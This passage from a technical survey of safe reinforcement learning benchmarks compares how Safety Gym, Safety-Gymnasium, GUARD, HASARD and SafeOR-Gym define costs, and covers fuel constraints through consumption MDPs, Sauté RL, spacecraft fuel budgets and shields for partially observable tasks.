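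The first case could mean 25 broken vases, and the second could mean one vase that the robot pushed along for a while. A robot that crosses a hazard at twice the speed is inside it for half as many steps, so its count is halved, although a faster collision with something solid would normally do more damage.

In Safety Gym's standard setting, the combined cost also cannot exceed 1 per step, so hitting a vase while the robot is inside a hazard adds nothing. Safety Gym also reports a separate cost for each kind of obstacle, and a user can easily choose to add these up instead.

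### What each obstacle tests

Hazards test whether a method can restrain the agent by itself. They neither reduce the reward nor impede the robot's movement, and driving through one can be the fastest route, so an agent that avoids them must have learned to do so from the cost.

Pillars are a weaker test of whether an agent keeps to a cost limit, because a robot that drives into one stops. The lost time reduces its return, so even an agent that ignores cost has a reason to steer around them. Vases fall in between, since the robot can push one aside and continue with little delay.

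Gremlins are moving obstacles, so the agent has to judge where they are going and time its own movements. They can hit the agent even when it stands still, if it is in their path. This matters because an agent can satisfy almost any limit on hazards by hardly moving.

Wrong buttons test whether the agent can tell a target from an obstacle when both are buttons. Pressing a button that just earned a reward may now add cost, so the agent cannot learn a fixed response to buttons and must attend to which one is highlighted.

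### The objection to non-physical hazards

All 18 environments with costs contain hazards, so one could object that the benchmark measures something quite unlike collision. Real obstacles stop a robot, knock it off course or damage it. A hazard does none of these, so a robot can cross one at full speed and keep earning reward. A method might learn to keep the number of steps that incur a cost below 25 without learning anything useful about avoiding a crash.

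Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), whose suite *GUARD* also extends Safety Gym, make a related complaint about Safety Gym's solid objects. They say the contact physics is naive and cannot represent more realistic cases, such as objects that bounce off each other.

Some real dangers are like hazards. Wet concrete or a restricted area will not stop a robot that drives in, and the harm is that the robot was there at all. The objection is weak for harms of this kind, although a cost of 1 per step may still measure them badly. Ray and colleagues claim only that practical safety problems in robotics inspired their obstacles, and say that the obstacles are not exact simulations.

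Where the harm is a collision, the designer can use solid obstacles, such as Safety Gym's pillars, vases and gremlins. But as described for pillars, once a collision slows the robot, the reward itself discourages collisions, and the task no longer separates methods that respect the cost from methods that ignore it. Hazards avoid this problem because they have no physical effect on the robot.

A second remedy is to make the cost grow with the depth of entry. Suppose that each step inside a hazard incurs a cost equal to the robot's depth as a fraction of the radius, so that the cost is 0 at the edge and 1 at the centre. Compare a path through the centre with a glancing path that stays at least 80% of the radius away from the centre. At the same speed, the glancing path spends 60% as many steps inside, so its total is 60% as high under the standard cost but about 16% as high under the depth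 cost. The depth cost also gives the agent a signal to turn back, since it falls as the robot heads out. But a fast crossing would still incur a lower total than a slow one, and correcting that would require a cost that also depends on speed.

The third option is to end the episode on contact. Brief and prolonged contact then count the same, and the limit on average cost becomes a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a collision during an episode. The agent also loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards, so, as with pillars, even an agent that ignores the cost signal has a strong reason to be careful. Early in training, when collisions are frequent, the agent may see so little of the task that it learns only to keep still.

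The objection is therefore a reason not to read a Safety Gym cost as an amount of damage. The benchmark can still be used more narrowly to test whether a method can keep the cost below a limit when the reward favors actions that raise it.

### What Safety-Gymnasium kept, repaired and added

Ji and colleagues kept Safety Gym's three robots, three tasks and five kinds of obstacle, but first replaced outdated software. Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, a package that connects MuJoCo to Python, and support for that package ended after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium uses MuJoCo directly. They report that it draws images twice as fast on an ordinary processor and installs with one command.

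They also adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car, which had tended to oscillate too much. The change is sensible, but the same robot now moves slightly differently in the two suites, so their scores are not strictly comparable, even on tasks of the same name.

The additions include two robots, a car with realistic steering and a four-legged Ant, and several tasks in which the danger is not an object on the floor. In Circle, the agent earns most by moving fast around a circle of radius d. With position (x, y) and velocity v, the reward is

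v · (−y, x) / (1 + | √(x² + y²) − d |),

and the cost is 1 whenever |x| exceeds a limit. The limit cuts off both sides of the circle. The agent has to leave its ideal path and run along the straight boundaries instead.

The velocity tasks have no obstacles. A simulated runner earns more reward the faster it moves, and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. (This rule follows the formula in the paper's appendix, although the main text describes the cost as the speed itself.) Reward and cost conflict at every step, whereas a navigating robot meets a hazard only occasionally. Ji and colleagues' agent, which ignored cost, incurred a cost of 944 per episode with Ant on the velocity task, compared with 45 with Ant at level 1 of Goal. But the robot only has to run more slowly to avoid the cost, which depends only on its speed.

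Another set of tasks uses two robotic hands. One hand catches a falling ball and throws it to the other, which puts it down at a target. The cost is 1 whenever a joint of the forefinger bends outside a permitted range. In one version, the joint can move 20 degrees either way, but the permitted range is only 10 degrees either way. The suite also has tasks in which several agents control different parts of one robot's body, each with its own limits.

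Camera input was the other main addition. Safety Gym also offered images, but only of plain geometric shapes. Ji and colleagues built a construction site and a race track, which the agent sees through a camera that can also measure depth. On the construction site, it may have to park at marked positions while staying out of dangerous areas and away from exhaust fans, or push a box past fuel drums. On the track, it has to keep off the grass and avoid objects at the roadside. The agent now has to recognise an obstacle before it can avoid it, which the lidar had made unnecessary.

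### Bullet-Safety-Gym and GUARD

Bullet-Safety-Gym moved the idea of Safety Gym to another physics simulator, PyBullet. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* describes it as a variant of Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. Zhao and colleagues credit it with high-fidelity robots but criticise it for having few types of robot and only navigation tasks.

The GUARD suite varies the robot, the task and the obstacles widely. It supports 11 robots, including a one-legged hopper, a humanoid, two robot arms fixed to a base and a drone with four propellers. The arms and the drone move in three dimensions, so GUARD adds floating spheres as hazards.

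Its tasks also require more than reaching a location. The Push task replaces Safety Gym's box with a ball, which can roll away. In Chase, the robot follows several targets that keep moving away from it. In Defense, the robot must keep targets out of a protected circle. The targets head for the circle but dodge the robot when it comes near.

GUARD's new obstacles, called ghosts, look like hazards but move slowly towards the robot. Users can set their speed and the distance at which they start the chase. Gremlins are dangerous because they might cross the robot's path, whereas ghosts pursue it. An agent that has learned to avoid hazards by waiting in an empty corner would still be at risk from ghosts.

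Zhao and colleagues tested the difference by replacing eight hazards with eight ghosts on the Goal task and keeping the rule for costs the same. For every robot, an agent that ignored cost incurred more of it with ghosts than with hazards. The gap in cost between some of the safe methods also widened. They conclude that harder obstacles make it easier to distinguish between methods, which is plausible, since several methods can look equally good when the task is easy.

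Because ghosts can be solid or passable, a researcher could test the objection to hazards by running the same task twice, changing only whether the obstacle blocks the robot, and checking whether the ranking of methods changes. Zhao and colleagues' test of difficulty varied the obstacles' movement instead. They also set the target cost to zero and found that several well-known methods had difficulty reaching it.

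### HASARD and learning from images

In most tasks in the suites described so far, a robot must reach one thing without touching another. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) argue that even the camera tasks in Safety-Gymnasium reduce to movement in two dimensions. They built six tasks on ViZDoom, a research platform that runs on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees a small first-person colour image with a 90-degree field of view, and an episode lasts 2,100 time steps, or one minute of play.

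| Task | What earns reward | What adds cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | carrying weapons to a delivery zone | carrying more than the weight limit |
| Remedy Rush | collecting health items | picking up a harmful item |
| Collateral Damage | hitting moving enemies with rockets | killing neutral characters |
| Volcanic Venture | collecting items among pools of lava | each step on lava |
| Precipice Plunge | descending into a cave | damage from falls |
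| Detonator's Dilemma | blowing up barrels | killing neutral characters, or injuring itself |

The costs measure harm in several ways. Lava works like a hazard in Safety Gym, in that it costs 1 per step and doesn't block the agent. Remedy Rush and Collateral Damage count events, so picking up 25 harmful items costs 25 however quickly the agent does it. In Precipice Plunge, the cost depends on how far the agent falls. A fall of up to 96 units does no damage, and each further unit costs 0.1. Armament Burden also has a graded cost, and an overloaded agent moves more slowly.

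Each task has three levels, and the higher ones add new kinds of difficulty as well as more of the existing ones. In Remedy Rush, the lights go out at intervals, and the agent must remember where the items were, wait, or find night-vision goggles, which turn the whole image green. Armament Burden adds worthless decoys that increase the agent's load, and level 3 also has pits of acid. In Volcanic Venture, the platforms start to change position, and at a higher level they also move up and down.

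Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps, which takes about two hours because the old game engine is fast, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They set the cost limits by experiment. The limits appear to be about 50 for Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge and about 5 for the other three, judging by the costs of the methods that track them. The table gives level 1 results for PPO, a standard learning method that here ignores cost, and for PPOPID, which continually adjusts the Lagrange multiplier and did best overall.

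| Task, level 1 | PPO reward | PPO cost | PPOPID reward | PPOPID cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7 | 109.3 | 9.0 | 49.8 |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.6 | 172.9 | 45.2 | 50.5 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.8 | 52.4 | 38.2 | 4.9 |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 5.0 |
| Precipice Plunge | 243.4 | 475.6 | 231.5 | 43.9 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7 | 14.3 | 26.5 | 5.3 |

The amount of reward given up for safety varies a great deal between tasks. In Precipice Plunge, PPOPID cut the cost by about 90% and gave up only 5% of the reward. PPO leaps straight down the cave, while PPOPID takes a winding staircase to the same place. In Collateral Damage, PPOPID gave up 45% of the reward. The agent has to pass up many shots there because rockets take time to arrive and have a wide blast.

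At level 3 of Precipice Plunge, PPOPID earned only 54, compared with PPO's 487. The average drop between rows of pillars there is 192 units, which incurs a cost of 9.6, so about five such drops use up the allowance. To go deeper, the agent must find pillars whose random height or movement makes the drop smaller.

A fixed penalty on cost did well on some tasks but was unreliable. On level 1 of Precipice Plunge, it gave the best reward of any method within the cost limit. On Remedy Rush, Tomilin and colleagues tried four penalty weights. A weight of 1 left the cost at 6.0, just above the apparent limit, while a weight of 2 reduced both cost and reward to almost nothing. Ray and colleagues had described this difficulty with fixed penalties in general terms.

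Agents earned more reward when they trained on the easier levels first. On Remedy Rush, an agent that spent 100 million steps on each level in turn finished with a reward of 18.8 at level 3, while one that spent all 300 million steps on level 3 reached 6.7. Both stayed within the limit. On Collateral Damage, starting with the easier levels raised the reward from 11.5 to 15.3.

Some of the difficulty comes from vision alone. PPOPID earned 21% more reward at level 2 of Armament Burden when each type of object appeared in its own flat colour. Adding a depth reading raised the reward by 34% at level 2 of Precipice Plunge, but this test used PPO, which ignores falls. The result therefore shows that depth helps the agent descend, but not whether it helps the agent do so safely.

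HASARD also has a hard mode with a limit of zero, which tests termination on contact. Depending on the task, a violation ends the episode or imposes a heavy loss within the game. For instance, touching lava kills the agent, and an overloaded agent drops everything it carries. At level 1, PPOLag, a simpler method that also adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, earned almost no reward on five of the six tasks because it had learned to avoid the danger by not attempting the task. Tomilin and colleagues suggest lowering the limit to zero gradually during training, but they did not try it.

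The exception was Precipice Plunge, where PPOLag earned a reward of 194. Its average cost was 0.65, while PPO, whose episodes ended at the first leap, averaged exactly 10. Tomilin and colleagues say that PPOLag reached the bottom without a single fall, but if each failure adds a cost of 10, it failed in about one episode out of 15.

PPO's behaviour in Armament Burden supports the concern about physical consequences. PPO receives no information about cost, but in hard mode it learned to leave heavy weapons alone because picking them up meant losing the whole load. Its reward was 14.0, compared with 9.7 in the ordinary version. A low cost in the hard mode of this task therefore does not show that a method responds to the cost limit.

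Tomilin and colleagues do not claim that skill in HASARD would carry over to a real vehicle or robot. The graphics are coarse, the physics is simple, and most of the actions are button presses. A simplified set of actions makes learning easier still. With the full set of 864 button combinations and two continuous aiming controls, PPOLag stayed within the limits, but its reward on level 1 of Precipice Plunge fell from 147 to 41.

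## Fuel and other limited resources

A robot stops incurring cost as soon as it leaves a hazard, but almost every move uses fuel, and that loss lasts until the robot refuels. A mistake early in a trip can therefore strand it much later. Whether a benchmark tests for this depends on how its designer represents fuel.

### Three ways to represent fuel

The simplest way to account for fuel is to subtract a penalty for its use from the reward, as Chow and colleagues did with their penalty of 1 per move. The agent then burns more fuel whenever the extra reward exceeds the extra penalty, and it can never run out of fuel. Because such a task has no constraint, any ordinary reinforcement learning method can handle it.

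A designer can instead record fuel use as a cost and limit its expected total per episode. This limits average consumption over many trips, which is the right constraint when those trips share one fuel supply. It also suits the methods built for CMDPs.

The strictest option is to make the fuel level part of the state. Each action lowers the level, certain states may restore it, and it must never fall below zero. This almost-sure constraint suits methods that plan with a model of the task, or that remove actions requiring more fuel than the agent has. A learning agent also needs to observe the level.

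### A trip between two stations

Suppose two fuel stations are 6 moves apart and a vehicle's tank holds 8 units. Each move uses 1 unit or, with probability 0.05, 2 units. A crossing then uses 6 × 1.05 = 6.3 units on average. The vehicle runs dry if at least 3 of the 6 moves use the double amount, which has probability

1 − 0.95⁶ − 6(0.05)(0.95⁵) − 15(0.05²)(0.95⁴) ≈ 0.0022,

or about 0.22% of crossings.

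The vehicle uses 6.3 units of fuel on average, so it easily meets a limit of 8 on expected use. It also meets a chance constraint that allows a 1% risk of running out. It violates the almost-sure constraint, because a crossing on which every move uses 2 units needs 12. If fuel use were only a penalty in the reward, the expected penalty would depend on the average of 6.3 units, and running out would add nothing to it.

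A limit on expected fuel use is a weak guide to the danger of running out. If the stations were 7 moves apart, average use would rise only to 7.35 units, still below 8, but the vehicle would run out of fuel in 4.4% of crossings. The average is much more useful for judging whether a shared supply will last. A fleet that makes 1,000 of the original crossings uses about 6,300 units in total, with a standard deviation of only 17, so a depot holding 6,400 units will almost certainly be enough.

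Whether the vehicle meets the chance constraint depends on how many crossings count as one episode. If it refuels at each end and an episode contains four crossings, the risk per episode is 0.9%, which is within the 1% limit. With five crossings, the risk is 1.1%, which exceeds the limit. Over 100 crossings, the chance of running out of fuel at least once is 20%.

### Consumption MDPs

A consumption MDP describes a task with a tank that the agent can refill. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, plus a tank capacity, a set of refill states, and the whole number of units that each action uses in each state. In a refill state, the tank is filled before the action, so an action that uses c units leaves the level at the capacity minus c. In any other state, the action lowers the current level by c. The agent fails if the level would fall below zero.

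The model grew out of a two-player version by Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Controller Synthesis for Consumption Games with Multiple Resource Types*. Their motivating example is the public transport company of Brno, which was considering replacing its diesel repair vans with natural gas cars. These had a shorter range and could refuel only at certain stations. The question was whether a car could always reach a station in time, wherever the next breakdowns happened. An opponent chooses the breakdowns, so the driver has to plan for the worst case. Brázdil and colleagues also allow several resources at once, such as fuel and time. The general problem is then computationally hard, but it becomes tractable when the number of resources and the amount used per move are both fixed.

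Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the opponent with chance and kept a single resource. The central quantity in their method is the lowest safe level of each state, meaning the least fuel with which the agent can avoid ever running out. Write L(s) for the lowest safe level of state s. The calculation has three steps:

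1. Set L(s) to infinity for every state.
2. Replace each L(s) by the minimum, over all actions, of the fuel that the action uses plus the largest L among the states it might lead to. Count L as 0 for a refill state that the action might lead to. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. If L exceeds the capacity at some refill state, an agent that fills up there can still be stranded. Stop treating that state as a refill state and start again. When no such state remains, any state whose L exceeds the capacity has no safe level.

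This calculation does not use the probabilities. A one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one, because the guarantee covers every outcome that can happen.

In the two-station example, each move can use up to 2 units of fuel, so the lowest safe level is 2 at one move from the nearest station, 4 at two moves and 6 in the middle. A vehicle that leaves a station with 8 units can safely drive two moves out and back forever. But it has at most 5 units when it reaches the middle, so it cannot cross without some risk, even if it is allowed to turn back.

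With a tank of 10, the vehicle can guarantee the crossing, even though a direct trip might need 12. If the first two moves use 1 unit each, it has 8 left. The next move takes it to the middle with at least 6 left, which is enough to finish whatever happens. If either of the first two moves uses 2 units, it turns back and refuels. About 90% of attempts continue past the first two moves, so the vehicle eventually crosses with probability one, and turning back adds only about a third of a move to the average trip.

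Two moves from the station, the right action depends on the fuel level, so the agent cannot choose it from position alone. Blahoudek and colleagues show that the agent needs only a few fuel thresholds at each state, such as "go on with 8 or more, otherwise turn back", rather than a separate instruction for every fuel level.

Their main theorem concerns tasks in which the agent must visit some target infinitely often with probability one and never run out of fuel. An algorithm can decide whether a suitable strategy exists, and find one if it does, in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description. The capacity is written in binary, so doubling it adds only one digit to the description. The proof assumes that every loop of moves uses some fuel. No comparable algorithm is known for the older energy models, in which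 the agent can recharge by different amounts along the way.

### Manhattan, Mars and underwater vehicles

The 2020 paper tests the method on an electric car in Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street. Each intersection is a state, and those near real fast-charging stations are refill states. Blahoudek and colleagues estimated energy use from travel-time data and reduced it to three possible amounts per street. Each action in a consumption MDP uses a fixed amount, so they added dummy states to represent the random choice among the three.

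The model has 7,378 states, including dummy states. An ordinary MDP must also include the charge level in the state, which increases the number of states to 527,475 for a capacity of 95. Above that capacity, the consumption method's running time levelled off, while the ordinary MDP's kept growing. The comparison favours the ordinary MDP because it counts only the first stage of solving that MDP.

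A second test, modelled on the Mars 2020 mission, has a rover with unlimited energy and a helicopter that recharges at the rover. On an n × n grid, the two vehicles' positions give n⁴ states. The method solved a version with 160,000 states in under seven minutes.

In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021) added tasks in which the agent has to reach a target only once. They tested the method on underwater vehicles in ocean currents, where a strong action always moves the vehicle as intended but uses much more energy than a weak one, which the current may divert. They compared their Python program with Storm, a general tool for checking probabilistic models, on 15 tasks with grids of up to 50 × 50 cells. Their program was faster on all but the small problems.

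The 2021 paper also shows a weakness of probability-one guarantees. On a 20 × 20 grid with one target and one refill state, the basic strategy reaches the target with probability one in theory, but it never did so within 200 steps in 10,000 simulated runs. The algorithm selects the action that needs the least fuel and breaks ties at random, even if one tied action reaches the target directly and another needs ten attempts on average.

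| Strategy | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Basic | more than 200 |
| Break ties in favour of the likelier route | 51.3 |
| Also ignore helpful outcomes with a probability below 0.3 | 19.5 |
| Also ignore helpful outcomes with a probability below 0.5 | 15.0 |

Every strategy in the table still guarantees that the agent won't run out of energy, because the method accounts for unlikely outcomes when assessing safety and ignores them only when assessing progress. The last strategy almost always uses strong actions, which save time but use more energy.

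These methods need a complete model of the task, and their guarantees depend on that model being accurate. In Manhattan, the guarantee would not cover a traffic jam that made the vehicle use more energy than the largest of the three amounts.

### Sauté RL

A learning agent without a model can still keep the running balance that Wachi and colleagues use for almost-sure constraints. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this remaining allowance, z, to the state, which lets them treat any cost limit as a tank without refills. The allowance starts at the cost limit d and changes at each step by

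zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − lₜ) / γ,

where lₜ is the cost at step t and γ is the discount factor for costs. A physical tank corresponds to γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, a vehicle that uses 1 unit per step would never exhaust an allowance of 100, because the division adds back exactly what each step removes.

Sootla and colleagues write the task as minimising a total. Each step adds its usual task cost while z is at least 0, but a large fixed penalty n replaces that cost once the resource is exhausted and z falls below 0. If n were infinite, any policy with a finite total would satisfy the limit with probability one. An infinite penalty is impractical for learning, so they use a finite n and prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as n grows. They also prove that the best action depends only on the original state and z.

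The value of n is much easier to choose than the fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues criticised, although the two methods may look similar. Adding a middle route of 8 moves and 1 crossing to the two-route task (6 moves with 2 crossings, or 10 moves with none) shows the difference. The limit is 1 crossing, so the middle route is the best that never breaks it. With a fixed penalty per crossing, the agent prefers the short route when the penalty is below 2 and the long route when it is above 2. All three routes tie at exactly 2, so no value selects the middle route alone. With the allowance in the state, the penalty applies only after the second crossing. If at least one move follows that crossing, any n above 3 makes the middle route the unique best choice.

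The choice of n matters more when no useful policy is certain to meet the limit. In the two-station example with a tank of 8, if crossing earns 100 and staying put earns nothing, the agent will cross when the total penalty for running out of fuel is below about 45,000 and stay put when it is higher. A finite penalty therefore implicitly sets a tolerated level of risk.

The other drawback is a larger state. Chow and colleagues' board has 625 cells. With a limit of 5 crossings and no discounting, the remaining allowance has 7 possible values (0 to 5, or overspent), which makes 4,375 combinations of cell and allowance. A second limit of the same size would multiply that number by 7 again. For a neural network, z is only one more input, but the agent still has to gather experience at different levels of z.

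In return, one policy can serve a whole range of limits, because the starting value of z is the limit and Sootla and colleagues can vary it during training. The method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, and they applied it to five existing algorithms, two of which learn a model of the task. They argue that the remaining allowance is a more intuitive sign of danger during an episode than the Lagrange multipliers that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues added to the state. That seems right for fuel, where the remaining allowance is the amount of fuel left.

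### SafeOR-Gym

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi et al., 2025) provides the broadest set of tasks with limited resources. Its nine environments come from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling. The paper tests eight algorithms with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The last column of the table shows how many kept their average cost over 10 evaluation episodes within that limit.

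| Environment | What the agent plans | What is limited | Algorithms within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNEnv | batch sizes in a chemical plant | materials and equipment | 0 of 8 |
| STNEnv | batches and the machine for each | materials and equipment | 0 of 8 |
| BlendingEnv | buying, mixing and selling liquids | storage and product quality | 0 of 8 |
| ASUEnv | production of liquefied gases | storage | 0 of 8 |
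| SchedMaintEnv | running and maintaining compressors | running time between services | 1 of 8 |
| GTEPEnv | building power stations and lines | generators per region | at least 4 of 8 |
| UCEnv | switching generators on and off | how fast and how often generators change | 5 of 8 |
| GridStorageEnv | generators and batteries on a power grid | battery charge and line capacity | 6 of 8 |
| InvMgmtEnv | orders in a supply chain | stock and order sizes | 8 of 8 |

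All the environments except GTEPEnv and UCEnv involve something that runs down or fills up. Even compressor maintenance resembles refuelling, since running the compressor uses up the time allowed before a failure, and servicing it restores that time.

The cost usually does not mean that a resource has run out. In RTNEnv, when an agent requests a batch for which the plant lacks material, the simulator reduces or cancels the batch and adds a cost for the correction. A shortage of raw material leads to a purchase, and its price is subtracted from the reward. The environment therefore uses both a price and a limit, but the agent never has to operate with an empty store that it cannot refill.

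The battery task is a weak test of battery limits. Every algorithm kept the charge within its bounds from the start of training, so this limit revealed no differences between them. The batteries in the test also lost no energy in charging, discharging or storage.

Of the eight algorithms, CPO, TRPOLag, FOCOPS, OnCRPO and P3O learn only from the current policy's experience, while DDPGLag, SACLag and SACPID also reuse older experience. The main comparison has eight test cases, including a version of SchedMaintEnv with random machine failures. The first group met the limit in 18 of 40 combinations of algorithm and case, and the second in 4 of 24. TRPOLag met it in five of the eight cases, the most of any algorithm. Ramanujam and colleagues also named TRPOLag the best performer on RTNEnv and STNEnv, where its cost was 71, nearly three times the limit. They rank algorithms by weighing reward against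 cost, so an algorithm can come first even if it exceeds the limit.

A high reward could also be a sign of failure. In SchedMaintEnv, where rewards are negative running costs, SACLag scored −274, better than TRPOLag's −1,273. But its constraint cost was 11,461, compared with 19.9 for TRPOLag. During training, SACLag also had among the highest rates of unmet demand and missed maintenance.

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures on the hardest tasks to the structure of those tasks. A small change in an action can switch a machine on or make a whole schedule impossible, and learning methods that adjust gradually handle such jumps poorly. Another difficulty appeared in BlendingEnv, where three algorithms stopped violating the storage limits but increasingly broke a rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time.

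Because most of the tasks involve no randomness, ordinary optimisation software can find the best possible reward, which is 11,266 in InvMgmtEnv. All eight algorithms easily met the limit in this task, keeping the cost at zero, but they managed the stock poorly. Their rewards ranged from −14,387 to 7,599, while a classical rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a threshold earned 10,949.

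The lack of randomness is a drawback for studying fuel constraints. If neither the task nor the policy is random, every episode has the same cost, so a limit on the average cost is also an almost-sure limit. Only the version with random machine failures could reveal a risk like the 0.22% chance of running out of fuel. CPO and TRPOLag met the limit in that version.

### Spacecraft and batteries

There appears to be no shared suite of fuel tasks as well established as Safety Gym, although drone research may have a lesser-known one. Small grid tasks such as Refuel include a fuel tank, and several groups have built their own spacecraft tasks. Spacecraft engineers measure fuel by Δv, the total change in velocity that the engines provide.

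Most of these tasks penalise fuel use. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection using Illumination* (2023), a spacecraft earns 0.1 for each new point it observes on another craft and receives a penalty proportional to Δv. The penalty is phased in during training so that the agent can learn to inspect before it learns to save fuel.

*Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (2025) describes how a penalty on fuel use can make learning unstable. An agent that has trouble reaching its destination must burn more fuel to get there, which increases the penalty, so the two parts of the reward conflict. The study therefore expressed the remaining error in position and velocity as the fuel needed to correct it, which gave both parts the same unit. Training then improved on a transfer from Earth to Mars and on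 a landing on the comet 67P.

*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) places a hard limit on electrical power. A safety filter enforces this limit during training, along with limits on position, velocity, attitude and temperature. Fuel use is instead treated as a result, which the paper compares with and without the filter.

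*Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Carer and Abdin, 2026) provides the clearest example of a fuel budget. A spacecraft moves between viewpoints around a navigation satellite, modelled as 10,000 surface points, with a fixed Δv budget for the whole inspection. Before each choice, the simulator calculates the engine burn needed to reach every viewpoint and removes any viewpoint whose burn would exceed the limit per manoeuvre or the remaining budget.

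This check covers only the next move, which is enough here because the spacecraft does not have to return to a fuel station. In a consumption MDP, an agent could have enough fuel for its next move but too little to reach a station afterwards. The check also uses the planned burn, but the simulated engine adds a random error to each burn, so actual fuel use can differ slightly from the plan. The agent does not observe its remaining fuel, so it can learn which viewpoints to visit but cannot directly adjust its choices to how much fuel is left.

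Carer and Abdin treat collision differently, because navigation and engine errors make it uncertain whether the spacecraft will stay out of the forbidden sphere around the satellite. One transfer planned to pass at the edge of the sphere had a 62% chance of entering it. They therefore limit the average share of transfers that enter the sphere and train the agent with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. They tested limits from 1% to 20% and report that the policy met them while staying within the fuel budget and observing nearly as much of the surface as possible. The policy entered the sphere less than half as often as a planner that used a fixed safety margin and had similar coverage.

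They call this a chance constraint, but the limit applies to each transfer, not to a whole inspection. If an inspection had 10 transfers, each with an independent 5% chance of entering the sphere, the spacecraft would enter it at least once in about 40% of inspections.

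## Obstacles and fuel together under partial observation

Carer and Abdin's simulator can check fuel and collision separately because their spacecraft never has to return to a fuel station. A rover that recharges along the way must consider both together, since every move around an obstacle also drains its battery. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) presents this problem in a task called Refuel, where the rover has only noisy readings of its position and charge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) uses Refuel and five other tasks to test learning agents with a shield, which uses a model of the task to remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

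### Refuel and Obstacle

In Refuel, the rover starts in one corner of a 6 × 6 grid and must reach the opposite corner. An obstacle lies on the diagonal between them. The battery holds at most 8 units, every move uses energy, and the rover can recharge fully at certain stations. The rover receives a reward of 10 for arriving and no penalty for moving or recharging. A collision or an empty battery ends the episode.

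The shortest route is 10 cells long. If a unit of charge moves it one cell, the rover cannot cross on one full battery. But its moves have uncertain outcomes, and Carr and colleagues describe a rover that depends on favourable ones to cross. It may need several attempts, turning back each time to recharge.

Suppose a rover uses one unit of fuel per move and its station lies 4 cells straight ahead, but an obstacle blocks the direct path and the detour takes 6 moves. With 5 units left, the rover can no longer reach the station. A fuel check that ignored the obstacle would still approve the direct path, which needs only 4 units, and a collision check that ignored fuel would approve the detour. The mistake was an earlier move that brought the rover here with less than 6 units, so the minimum safe fuel level for each cell has to account for obstacles. If the battery reading could mean either 5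 or 6 units, the rover must plan as though it had 5.

Obstacle is a maze with fixed traps and an exit. The agent is unsure where it started and how far each move carries it, and it observes only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or neither. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) describes an 8 × 8 version with four possible starting cells and five traps, where a move sometimes slips and covers two cells instead of one. The reward is −1 for each move, −1,000 for falling into a trap and 1,000 for reaching the exit. As on Chow and colleagues' board, moving lowers the agent's reward but uses up no limited resource.

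### Belief supports and the reach-avoid requirement

Both tasks are partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent does not see the state s. After each action, it instead receives an observation z with probability O(z | s). Several states can produce the same observation, so the best action may depend on everything the agent has done and observed so far.

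The belief support is the set of states the agent might be in. Suppose this set is B, and the agent takes action a and then observes z. The new set is

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }.

In other words, it contains every state that the action might have led to, except those that could not have produced the observation.

A reach-avoid requirement combines two almost-sure constraints. The agent must reach a goal state with probability one and have zero probability of entering a bad state. In Refuel, the goal is the far corner, and the bad states are collisions and an empty battery.

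Junges and colleagues use the fact that only the belief support matters for this requirement. If a safe policy exists for one probability distribution over the states in B, one exists for any other distribution over the same states.

In one example, a row of five cells has a trap in cell 4. Moving right carries the agent one or two cells, and passing over the trap is harmless. Moving down from cell 1 leads to a trap, while moving down from cell 2 or 3 leads to the exit. The agent cannot tell cells 1, 2 and 3 apart.

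| The agent might be in | Moving right may lead to | Moving down leads to | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | cell 2 or 3 | a trap | right |
| cell 2 | cell 3 or the trap | the exit | down |
| cell 2 or 3 | cell 3, cell 5 or the trap | the exit | down |
| cell 1 or 2 | cell 2, cell 3 or the trap | a trap or the exit | none |

An agent in cell 1 or cell 2 can stay safe if it knows which cell it is in, but no single action is safe in both. A shield therefore has to prevent this kind of uncertainty about position as well as the fall.

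### How a shield is computed and applied

The difficulty is the number of belief supports. The 6 × 6 Obstacle task has only 37 states but about 1.1 billion belief supports. That is roughly 2³⁰, the number of subsets of 30 cells that look the same. Refuel has 270 states and 5.6 × 10¹⁴ belief supports. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all by working backwards from the goal:

1. Write down which states each action might lead to from each state, and which observation each state produces.
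2. Mark the bad states. Also mark any state from which even an agent that could see everything would risk entering one.
3. Start a collection of safe belief supports, called the winning region, with the goal states.
4. Ask a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, for a simple policy that handles some new belief support. The policy must have no possible path to a bad state. From every state it might visit, it must also have a possible path to the goal or to the winning region.
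5. Add the new belief support and all its subsets to the region. Repeat until the solver finds nothing new.

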